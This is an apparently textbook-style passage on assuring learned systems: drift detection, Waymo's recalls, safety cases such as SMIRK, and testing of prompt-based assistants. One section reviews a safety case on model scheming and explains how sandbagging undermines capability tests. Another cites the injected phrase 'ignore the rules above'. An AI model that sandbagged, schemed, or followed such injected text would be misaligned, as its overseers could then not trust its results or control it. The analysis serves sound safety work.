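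| Familiar, alarm (false alarm) | 4,950 | 29,700 |
| Familiar, no alarm | 94,050 | 69,300 |

The strict threshold misses about two thirds of the unfamiliar images. The sensitive one misses fewer than a quarter, but it raises an alarm on 30% of ordinary images, and only one alarm in 40 is justified. Even with the strict threshold, a camera that takes ten pictures a second would set off a false alarm every two seconds on average. Designers can require five alarms in a row before the car reacts, but this delays the reaction by 0.4 seconds, and the switching rule has to allow for the 8 metres that a car at 20 m/s travels in that time.

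Monitoring is harder under realistic shift because many changes are harmless. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in which the monitor had to accept blurred photographs and drawings of known classes while still rejecting new classes. Scores fell sharply because the monitors tended to flag changes of style as well as changes of subject, so a monitor like this in a car might react whenever it rains.

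A model's errors also don't always fall on unfamiliar images. The detector that missed people in wheelchairs in clear daylight would be wrong about images that look mostly ordinary, and it may be right about many strange ones. Joris Guérin and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors. Their standard suits the purpose of an envelope better, though it requires labelled examples of those errors.

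### Data drift and concept drift

Some changes are visible only across many inputs. Data drift is a change in how common each kind of input is. Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input. For the temperature detector in the factory, a hot summer causes data drift, because readings of 85°C become more common but still mean the machine is healthy. A new lubricant that breaks down at 80°C causes concept drift, because a reading of 85°C no longer means the machine is healthy.

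A team can detect data drift without labels by comparing recent inputs with a reference sample. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of readings at or below each value in the two samples and takes the largest difference. With 500 readings in each sample, a difference above about 0.086 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If 10% of the old readings and 25% of the new ones exceed 85°C, the largest difference is at least 0.15, so the test raises an alarm.

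With 100,000 readings in each sample, the limit falls to about 0.006, and the test will detect changes too small to matter. A factory that tests 200 stable sensors every week at the 5% level should expect about ten false alarms a week. The test only compares inputs, so it cannot show whether the model has become less accurate.

Concept drift can leave the inputs looking the same, so detecting it usually requires correct answers to compare with the model's outputs. A method that João Gama and colleagues published in 2004 tracks the model's error rate p and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/n) over n cases. It records the values of p and s when their sum is lowest, as p_min and s_min, and reports drift when the current p + s exceeds p_min + 3s_min. If the lowest sum occurs after 20 errors in 2,000 readings, p_min is 1% and s_min is 0.22%, so the limit is about 1.7%.

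The correct answers may arrive late or never. If the detector stops a machine, nobody finds out whether it would have failed unless an engineer opens it up. If the detector outputs "normal", a fault may take weeks to appear.

An engineer who learned about the new lubricant could change 90 to 80 in a written rule. A drift alarm for a trained model doesn't identify a number to change, so the team usually collects new examples, labels them and retrains. The old labels are still correct after data drift, so the team can add to them, but after concept drift some are wrong, and the model will learn the old answer from them unless someone removes them. Retraining can also change outputs the team didn't intend to change, so the new version needs new tests. In the meantime, the team can narrow the operational design domain or hand decisions to a fallback.

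### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo has narrowed the domain of its whole fleet twice in 2026 because its cars drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. It reported the first case to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

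Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more priority. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Outside the driving software, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help. According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. Passenger rides came back gradually from late July (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

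The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and on 30 November the only remedy was still to keep them off freeways.

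Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". The company told regulators that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, a car may enter a closed lane in "unusual circumstances". Waymo also points to its low rate of injury crashes, and it has continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

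It is hard to call the events "isolated" when there were 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn, and several cars made the same mistake in one place. Copies of the same software tend to fail together when they meet the same conditions. But the counts don't show that the June update was useless. Judging that would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period or, better, how many closures they passed. The absence of collisions is evidence about the consequences so far, but even if one event in ten ended in a collision, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 24 events.

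### When the envelope fails

If the software doesn't recognise a closed lane, a monitor that uses the same output won't either. The RSS distance rule would have helped little, because a closed lane may contain no traffic, which makes the gap ahead look ample. A monitor gives more protection if it uses a different source of information. A list of planned closures doesn't depend on the cameras, and neither does a ban on freeway driving, which a simple program can enforce from a map. But the list can be out of date, and it cannot include a traffic break that police started a minute ago.

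Waymo's second cause, the wrong priority, is a problem with the specification. A rule against crossing a line of cones is not enough, because a car may have to cross it to avoid a crash. The envelope also needs an order of priority among hazards, and someone has to decide what counts as a construction zone, including whether three cones around a pothole do.

Even a precise rule can be difficult to carry out. A car that has stopped for a school bus should stay stopped while the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped correctly and then moved off too early. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed.

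The other recall in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. If the car stopped treating the signal as binding once the officer was out of view, the fault resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's system discarded an object's history. A monitor could make the car follow the last command until an officer gives another, but only if someone had thought of that case. Waymo completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

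The fallback can be dangerous too. For the factory machine, cutting the power is nearly always safe. A car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash behind it, and one that stops in a construction zone may block the workers' vehicles. Waymo's June remedy, slowing down when the car may be in a construction zone, is a compromise that reduces the harm if the car is in one and has little downside if it is not. An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, so its fallback must be able to fly and land it.

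Some learned components have no simple fallback that can do the same task. A basic flight controller can take over from a sophisticated one, but nobody has a verified program that recognises pedestrians. The fallback for a pedestrian detector has to do something cruder, such as braking for any object in the lane, as Salay and Czarnecki recommend.

Crude limits are the easiest to verify, but they often sacrifice the most service. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded section of a 40 mph road that it could not cross, and the company changed its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Keeping every car off the freeway prevents all freeway incursions, but it also removes the service the software was built to provide. To resume freeway service in California, Waymo must show the DMV that its system can reliably detect and respond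 to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

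## Assurance cases, guidelines and standards

Tests, proofs and driving records can each answer only part of the question of whether Waymo's cars are safe enough for California's freeways. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to the conclusion that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965.

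### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

In the scheme that Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe, a claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims have to be broken down first. To claim that a car brakes in time for pedestrians on rural roads in daylight, engineers might argue for four narrower claims:

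- The requirements cover every serious hazard, supported by a hazard analysis and its review.
- The detector finds pedestrians often enough, supported by tests on held-out images.
- The braking program responds correctly to every detection, supported by a proof.
- Conditions on the road stay like those in the tests, supported by a runtime monitor.

The main claim needs all four, so a perfect proof about the braking program can't make up for a detector that misses people.

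A case also rests on assumptions that it does not establish, such as that the brakes can slow the car at a rate of at least 6 m/s². A defeater is a doubt that would undermine the case if it proved correct. For example, a recorded collision would count against the claim itself. If test images had leaked into the training data, the evidence would be unreliable. If the test images included no wheelchair users, the evidence could be accurate and still not support a claim about all pedestrians. Whoever writes the case has to answer each defeater, change the system, or accept the remaining risk openly.

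### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. Translate them into requirements that a team can check on a model.
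3. Derive requirements for the data, then collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify the model with data that had no influence on its development.
6. Integrate the model into the system and test the whole.

At the end of each stage, the team builds a section of argument from a template. The whole process uses or produces 34 documents, datasets and other items. If a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

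The second stage largely takes the place of a written specification. In one of the guidance's examples, a component must identify pedestrians near a crossing "in their correct position". One resulting requirement limits the box the model draws around a person to at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. A tester can measure whether the model meets this limit, but someone still has to argue that 10% is tight enough.

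AMLAS assumes that the system's own safety requirements are right and leaves the wider safety case to justify them, so it would not by itself have caught the omission of jaywalkers in Tempe. It also focuses on models that learn from labelled data before they go into service.

The word "validation" can also mislead readers of an assurance case. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, point out that machine learning engineers use it for the checks that developers run repeatedly during training. Software engineers use it to mean an independent assessment of whether the system meets its users' needs. A reviewer who confuses the two could mistake a developer's tuning for an independent assessment.

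### SMIRK's requirements and results

The SMIRK emergency braking system has one of the few complete public safety cases for a learned component. Its radar detects objects less than four seconds from a collision. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and an autoencoder can reject the image as unfamiliar. SMIRK exists only in a simulator and is designed for clear days on rural roads, with a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian.

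The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking for something that is not a pedestrian, which it calls ghost braking. It judged missing a pedestrian to be more severe, but the driver can still brake in that case, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking. The limit on false detections is therefore much stricter than the limit on misses.

To produce data, the team ran eight simulated people through 616 scenes each, and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, through 20 each. It used three of the people for training, two for internal tests and the other three for verification. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification on 208,884 images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* gives these results:

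| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The first row understates the detector, because the total includes images with no pedestrian.)

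The paper concludes that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row makes that doubtful. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, while the test allowed them in 3%. The complete system had them in 2.3%, so it passed the test but did not meet the written requirement. One of the two limits may be a mistake.

The average results also hide a large difference between pedestrians. The detector alone made too many false detections, so SMIRK needs the autoencoder. But the autoencoder also rejected real people, and more than nine tenths of the additional misses involved a construction worker, one of the three people in the verification set. With the autoencoder, SMIRK missed the worker in 2,600 of about 67,600 images, up from 54. Misses of a woman in business clothes rose only from 74 to 87. The training set contained three adults in casual or business clothes, so the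 autoencoder probably treated work clothes as unfamiliar. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in later images. The published log of known weaknesses lists partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and unreliable rejection at close range, but not construction workers.

In 25 simulated scenes with a pedestrian, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. Both collisions counted as passes, because the requirement was to start braking. SMIRK ignored all the simple shapes, and it passed again when the team varied every scene by up to 10%.

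The argument has weaknesses that more tests of this kind would not fix. The team took the 93% threshold from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it worked for SMIRK, but only in the simulator. Most of the remaining false detections were of distant children whose bounding boxes were the wrong size, and braking for them would have been correct. The false detection rate is therefore a poor measure of the hazard it is meant to control. Outsiders can find such problems because the team published its requirements, code and data. This openness made the industrial partners fear liability, so the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what.

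Other published examples also come mainly from research platforms. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists work on the open-source Baidu Apollo driving system and on Quanser's research vehicles. The paper's own safety case covers SimLingo, a simulated car that takes instructions in ordinary language. This case needs two new claims, that the car carries out safe instructions and that it refuses dangerous ones, such as an instruction to reverse towards a pedestrian.

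### Why some uses need more evidence

JST CRDS's three factors (the severity of mistakes, the weight given to the model's output and the difficulty of controlling the environment) can be connected to the amount of testing with a little arithmetic. Suppose a component faces N dangerous situations a year and errs with probability p. A share w of its errors leads to harm because nobody corrects them, and each of those causes harm h. To keep the yearly harm below a limit H, the team needs

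N p w h ≤ H, so p ≤ H / (N w h).

The zero-failure bound implies that showing this takes about 3/p = 3Nwh/H trials without an error, so the number of trials is proportional to both the severity h and the weight w.

If a fleet meets a million pedestrians in its path each year, the limit is one collision a year, and human drivers correct 90% of the detector's misses, the detector can miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000. Showing this takes about 300,000 trials without a miss. Without drivers, the detector can miss at most one in a million, which takes about three million trials to show. If the fleet works in ten kinds of weather and nobody knows how common each will be, the team may have to show the same rate in each, which takes about 30 million trials in total.

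The 90% figure for drivers is an assumption that needs evidence, as the inattentive operator in Tempe showed. Hawkins and colleagues tell teams that rely on a person as a safeguard to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

### What replaces traceability to code

Safety standards for ordinary software call for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. A neural network has no specific line of code for recognising pedestrians, so SMIRK's team instead traced each requirement to the data meant to train or test the network on it. For example, the requirement to find pedestrians of any size leads to a requirement for images at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. This link is weaker than a link to code, because a model trained on the right images may still not learn to meet the requirement.

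The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) builds this kind of tracing into a W-shaped process, which joins two Vs. Developers work down from the requirements, through the data, to training, and then up to a check of the trained model at the middle peak of the W. They go down again to convert the model into software for the aircraft's computer, and up through tests of that software. They finish with an independent check of the data and the training, and a check against the original requirements. Conversion can change a model's outputs, for example by storing its weights less precisely, so a good result for the trained model is not enough to approve the version that flies.

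For cars, ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning parts. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but can't handle a situation, as when the Tempe car's software didn't account for jaywalkers. It excludes deliberate attacks. Under ISO 21448, engineers test the dangerous scenarios they know about, search for others, and change the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI components, including the quality of their datasets, and ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of the whole automated driving system.

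UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the manufacturer to explain why its product is safe. It sets no numerical safety targets, which lets it keep up with new technology but makes the quality of the manufacturer's argument, and of its review, much more important.

Two complementary Japanese guidelines cover many industries. AIQM, from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, starts from quality in use, meaning what the whole system delivers to its users. It then derives the external quality that the learned component must show, and then the internal quality of the data and model. QA4AI, from an industry and research consortium, provides checklists on five subjects: data integrity, model robustness, system quality, process agility and customer expectations.

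| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Full international standard since 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification since 2024 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Technical specification since 2025 |
| UL 4600 | First published in 2020; third edition, with more on trucks, 2023 |
| EASA's AI Concept Paper | Guidance; comments on the proposed third issue closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA's AI rules | First proposal published in November 2025; rules for each area of aviation still to come in September 2026 |
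| AIQM and QA4AI | Voluntary guidelines, first published in 2020 and 2019; revisions now cover generative AI |
| Technical standards for the EU AI Act | In development at the start of 2026 |

Specifications such as ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 let industry use a text before it has enough agreement or experience for a full standard.

In aviation, the binding rules are still unfinished. EASA's first proposal turns the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into detailed specifications for aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this framework to each area of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026.

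The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, and European standards bodies are writing the technical detail. Once the EU has formally adopted such a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. Until then, each company has to make its own case that it meets them. Carmakers will meet the Act's safety requirements through the existing approval process for vehicles, which avoids a second set of checks.

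### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose a safety case needs five claims to be true and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% sure that all five are true. If nobody knows how the doubts are related, the figure could be as low as 75%. With 50 such claims and independent doubts, it would be about 8%. Long safety cases therefore seem unable to justify high confidence if even a small doubt remains about every claim. The original 95% is also usually a matter of judgement.

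Some engineers avoid such numbers and search for defeaters until no credible one remains. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) point out that this approach is limited because a defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. Months of good performance therefore can't gradually strengthen the claim.

Their alternative uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r good observations and s bad ones,

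b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

They tried it on a network that detects traffic cones. In tests before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so b = 0.956, d = 0.043 and u = 0.001. They then increased the uncertainty because the quality of the test data was uncertain.

In operation, the method uses a safety performance indicator, which is UL 4600's term for a measurement with a limit attached to a particular claim. Here a video frame violates the limit if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the method updates the opinion. It first adds the new observations to the old ones, which reduces uncertainty, and then moves part of the belief into disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief that the ten frames produced.

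One bad frame in ten gives a disbelief of 1/12, which would lower belief by roughly a twelfth, from 0.956 in the test figures above to about 0.88. A standard Bayesian update would treat the frames as ten more observations among more than 2,400, and would hardly change the estimate. Herd and Heinemann chose the heavier penalty so that operators respond to a violation quickly. The resulting belief value is closer to an alarm level than to the probability that the claim is true.

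They tested the method in a driving simulator. When some cones hid others and the network missed several, belief fell sharply and recovered slowly. Belief rose gradually in a stretch without violations, and considerable uncertainty remained after a short night drive. So the method behaved as intended, but they did not test whether low belief predicts accidents.

The method would be harder to use on a real road, where a car doesn't have the simulator's list of cone positions and so can't count the cones it has missed. The published procedure also counts a frame without cones as a success, so an hour on a road without cones would raise confidence in cone detection. The method also assumes that each group of ten frames is independent of the next, although successive groups often show the same scene.

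### Criticisms of assurance cases

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge. The SMIRK safety case supports them, since a reader can compare the requirement for five-image sequences with the test and find the mismatch. But this works only if somebody outside the project has access to the details and checks them.

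Another criticism is that assurance cases use evidence about how a team worked in place of evidence about how the system behaves. Companies can already buy certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, but such a certificate is little evidence that a particular detector finds wheelchair users. Good process is especially weak evidence for a trained model, because D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of the same model differed so much in stress tests.

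Feakins and colleagues, by contrast, argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not simply because it didn't crash in tests. Both positions are partly right. Test results mean little unless the team kept the test data away from the developers, and only evidence about the process can show that it did. For learned components, process records are more useful for showing that test results can be trusted than as a replacement for them.

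Independent review can also be weak. A separate company verified SMIRK's model, but that company was part of the same research project. UL 4600's flexible approach depends on reviewers who can tell a good explanation from one that is merely plausible. Outside review of safety cases for the most advanced AI models has only begun.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Lee and colleagues explain why frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, are difficult to fit into a traditional safety case. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so no design document lists them. A company that builds on another company's model may also find that it has changed without notice.

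In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled person and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances.
- Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

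The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged both in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the review, with little involvement from Google DeepMind. To counter confirmation bias, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

Against the first premise, the reviewers pointed to disasters that needed no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. That loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, so CrowdStrike is a better example.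 The faulty update was an accident, but it shows that one change in the right place can get past ordinary controls. A scheming model with the same access might need to make only one such change.

The reviewers challenged the second premise by asking how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the abilities than if it had them. Suppose a model without an ability fails a test 95% of the time and a model with it fails 10% of the time. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely from the model that lacks the ability. But if half of the capable models fail on purpose, or sandbag, the failure rate among capable models rises to 55% and the ratio drops to 1.7. The reviewers found no proof that Gemini was not sandbagging. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the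 abilities in real use.

The safety case also left "severe harm" undefined. It did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's employees, who number about 185,000.

The review is biased towards Assurance 2.0, the method the reviewers applied, which Bloomfield helped to create. Some of the faults they list are therefore departures from that method's rules, not errors of reasoning. They also judged the case as a basis for deployment, although they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. Neither point affects the doubts about CrowdStrike and sandbagging. The reviewers praised the company for publishing the case and attributed the case's gaps to the state of the field.

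*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2025), by Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the more general argument behind the review. They argue that engineers of critical systems need to understand a component's behaviour almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend trusting the learned part as little as possible and guarding it with simpler components. This is the reasoning behind Simplex, but they acknowledge that the approach is limited because the guard may itself need machine learning.

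Feakins and colleagues instead object that most work on frontier safety cases starts when a model is ready for release. They want the case to begin before training and continue until the model is retired. They also criticise a published template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. Their comparison with aircraft is less convincing. Aerospace engineers know which design decisions prevent an engine from failing, but AI developers know far less about which training decisions prevent a model from deceiving people. A record of training decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety for now.

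Starting earlier would also leave more time for outside review. Barrett and colleagues spent four person-months, which covered only one round of criticism, and they expect developers under commercial pressure to want a quicker process.

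## Applications that run on a generative model

Many products now contain a generative model. Suppose the factory with the temperature sensor adds an assistant that answers operators' questions about its machines. An outside supplier trained the assistant's model. The factory's developers write a prompt, which the application sends to the model along with each question and the relevant pages of the manual. Part of the prompt might read: "Answer only from the manual. Never advise restarting a machine that stopped because it was hot."

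Unlike SMIRK's team, the factory's developers have no training data to which they could trace each requirement. Operators can type anything. Most questions have many acceptable answers, so a tester rarely has one correct output to compare with. The supplier may also replace the model. However, the developers can change the assistant's behaviour in a minute by rewriting a sentence in its prompt.

### Prompts as program text and as specifications

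The prompt serves as source code, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow it. A line of code that blocks restarts above 90°C blocks all of them, while the sentence in the prompt only makes bad advice less likely. The sentence also doesn't define "hot". A compiler would reject an undefined name, but a model produces an answer anyway, and that answer may be a refusal to discuss a restart at 60°C because an operator wrote that the casing was hot to the touch. Replacing "hot" with "above 90°C" would help, but the model processes the whole prompt for every answer, so the edit could also change replies about oil changes, much as retraining can through entanglement.

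The model receives operators' text through the same input as the developers' instructions. If an operator pastes in a report that contains the words "ignore the rules above", the model may treat them as an instruction. Developers who need a guarantee can put the 90°C check in ordinary code that reads the sensor and locks the restart button, regardless of what the assistant advises.

For many of these products, the prompt is also the closest thing to a written specification. *From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "prompt artifact" for everything a team deliberately assembles to guide a model, including instructions, examples, constraints and background information. It recommends that teams review these artifacts and keep every version, as they do with code, and record the model version, evaluation criteria and known limitations with them.

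A prompt is a poor specification by itself. "Answer only from the manual" doesn't specify how many lapses in 1,000 answers are tolerable. Developers also add wording just because it works, such as a rule repeated in capital letters, and later readers can't tell it apart from the requirements. A team that checks the assistant only against its prompt won't discover any requirements the prompt left out.

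### Evaluation-driven development

A team can instead write down how it will judge the replies before it settles the prompt. This is called evaluation-driven development, and it goes round in a loop:

1. Collect cases, such as real questions from operators, questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous, and questions the assistant should decline.
2. Write a scoring rule for each case.
3. Run all the cases and read the failures.
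4. Change the prompt.
5. Rerun all the cases, including those that passed, and compare the results case by case.

When the assistant fails on a question in use, the team adds that question to the collection. Scoring rules need as much care as the prompt. A rule that fails any reply containing "restart the machine" would also fail "Do not restart the machine". To write the rules, the developers must also decide what "hot" means. The cases then act as a partial specification. Like a training set, they cover only the situations that somebody has collected.

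De Martino and colleagues report that participants in a 2026 workshop said teams often rely on expertise, manual review and informal tests, and learn to write prompts by trial and error. Only six people took part in the discussion, which concerned prompts for software engineering tasks, so it shows that informal practice exists but not how common it is.

### Emely, a job interviewer in Swedish

*Quality Assurance of Generative Dialog Models in an Evolving Conversational Agent* (Borg, Hagelborn and colleagues, 2022), which predates ChatGPT, is one of the first detailed accounts of turning requirements for a conversational model into automated tests. It describes work with the developers of Emely, a conversational agent that lets newcomers to Sweden practise job interviews. The consultancy NordAxon built Emely with the city of Helsingborg. NordAxon had trained Facebook's open model Blenderbot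 further on interview dialogues, so it had more control than a team that only writes prompts, but it faced the same testing problem.

The team drew up 38 requirements and dropped one as out of scope. It judged two others impossible to test automatically and scored the rest for value, effort and novelty. Some were trivial to check, such as a limit of 220 characters per reply. A consistent persona scored highest for value but also for effort, so the team designed no test for it. The team designed tests for 15 requirements in all. The published requirements omit the pass thresholds because these were commercially sensitive and the developers wanted to adjust them in the tests.

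An unmodified Blenderbot model played the job applicant. Each version of Emely's model answered 50 prompts in each of 200 conversations, for a total of 10,000 replies. At random points, the test program replaced the applicant's line with a fact, such as "I studied at Shiraz University", and later asked Emely about it. Another model extracted the answer from Emely's reply.

| Problem | Count | Version 0.2 | Version 0.3 | Version 0.4 | Blenderbot |
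|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Replies flagged, of 10,000 | 391 | 350 | 398 | 526 |
| Repeated questions | Total | 670 | 1,176 | 1,159 | 617 |
| Stuttering | Conversations, of 200 | 192 | 183 | 20 | 190 |
| Incoherent replies | Conversations, of 200 | 122 | 79 | 71 | 114 |
| Contradicting itself | Share of conversations tested | 92% | 69% | 91% | 83% |
| Forgetting the user's facts | Conversations, of 200 | 179 | 181 | 173 | 199 |

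The tests showed that stuttering, such as an early reply consisting of 64 z's, nearly disappeared between versions 0.2 and 0.4 of Emely, but the number of repeated questions rose by almost three quarters. A single score would have hidden this trade-off. Borg and colleagues attribute version 0.3's better result on contradictions to normal variation. That seems unlikely, because with nearly 200 separate conversations per version, chance would almost never produce a gap of more than 20 points. The differences in toxic language between versions, however, are small enough to be due to chance.

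The researchers also checked the tests against human judgement, which varied widely. Six of them read the same 50 replies and marked any that seemed tactless. One marked none and another marked 20. The toxicity test caught 88% of the replies that at least two people had marked, but only 28% of the replies it flagged were among them. The memory test was right about 97% of the failures it flagged, but it missed 15% of all failures. When asked "Where did I use to work?", the model could pass by talking about a job of its own. For yes-or-no questions, the test counted anything other than a "no" as a "yes", so "What do you mean by that?" could also pass.

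Six of the 15 tests showed differences between versions of Emely. The researchers dropped another because its scores were useless for judging a single reply. The other eight were harder variants of the memory test, with problems such as typing mistakes and missing words. The researchers reported no results for these because every version failed the basic memory test. NordAxon responded partly by having Emely warn users at the start that its memory is poor.

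### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely one, which should make the reply repeatable.

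Even at zero temperature, a model often gives different replies to the same request. Suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This causes small rounding differences, which are also a problem for neural network verifiers. When two tokens are nearly tied, these differences can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then diverge. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to an open model 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When they rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the size of the group, all 1,000 replies were the same. An application's replies can also vary for reasons outside the model, such as a search that returns different pages of the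 manual.

Repeatability would make debugging easier, but a wrong answer that never changes is still wrong, and operators will phrase the question differently anyway. Developers therefore need to know how often each task succeeds. If the assistant does a task correctly 90% of the time, the chance that it succeeds in all of eight independent attempts is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

This applies to one task with a constant success rate. An average of 90% over 100 tasks could also mean that 90 tasks always succeed and ten always fail. In that case, 90% of the tasks would succeed eight times out of eight, and the developers would have ten faults to find. If every task instead succeeds 90% of the time, an operator who got a good answer yesterday can't rely on getting one today. Running each case once can't distinguish these two possibilities.

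Variation also complicates the comparison in step 5. A task with a 90% success rate will pass before an edit and fail after it 9% of the time, even if the edit changed nothing. With 100 such tasks, the team would see about nine apparent negative flips. Running each task eight times before the edit and eight times after is much more informative, because a task with a 90% success rate has less than one chance in 1,000 of succeeding three times or fewer out of eight. De Martino and colleagues regard it as an open problem to define a regression when some variation is normal. The factory can accept a changed phrase but not one reply in eight that recommends restarting an overheated machine, so the tolerance has to differ from case to case.

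### Models as judges

Testing each edit to the prompt on 500 cases, with eight runs per case, produces 4,000 replies. Few teams can grade them all by hand, so many use another language model as a judge, with the scoring rules in its prompt.

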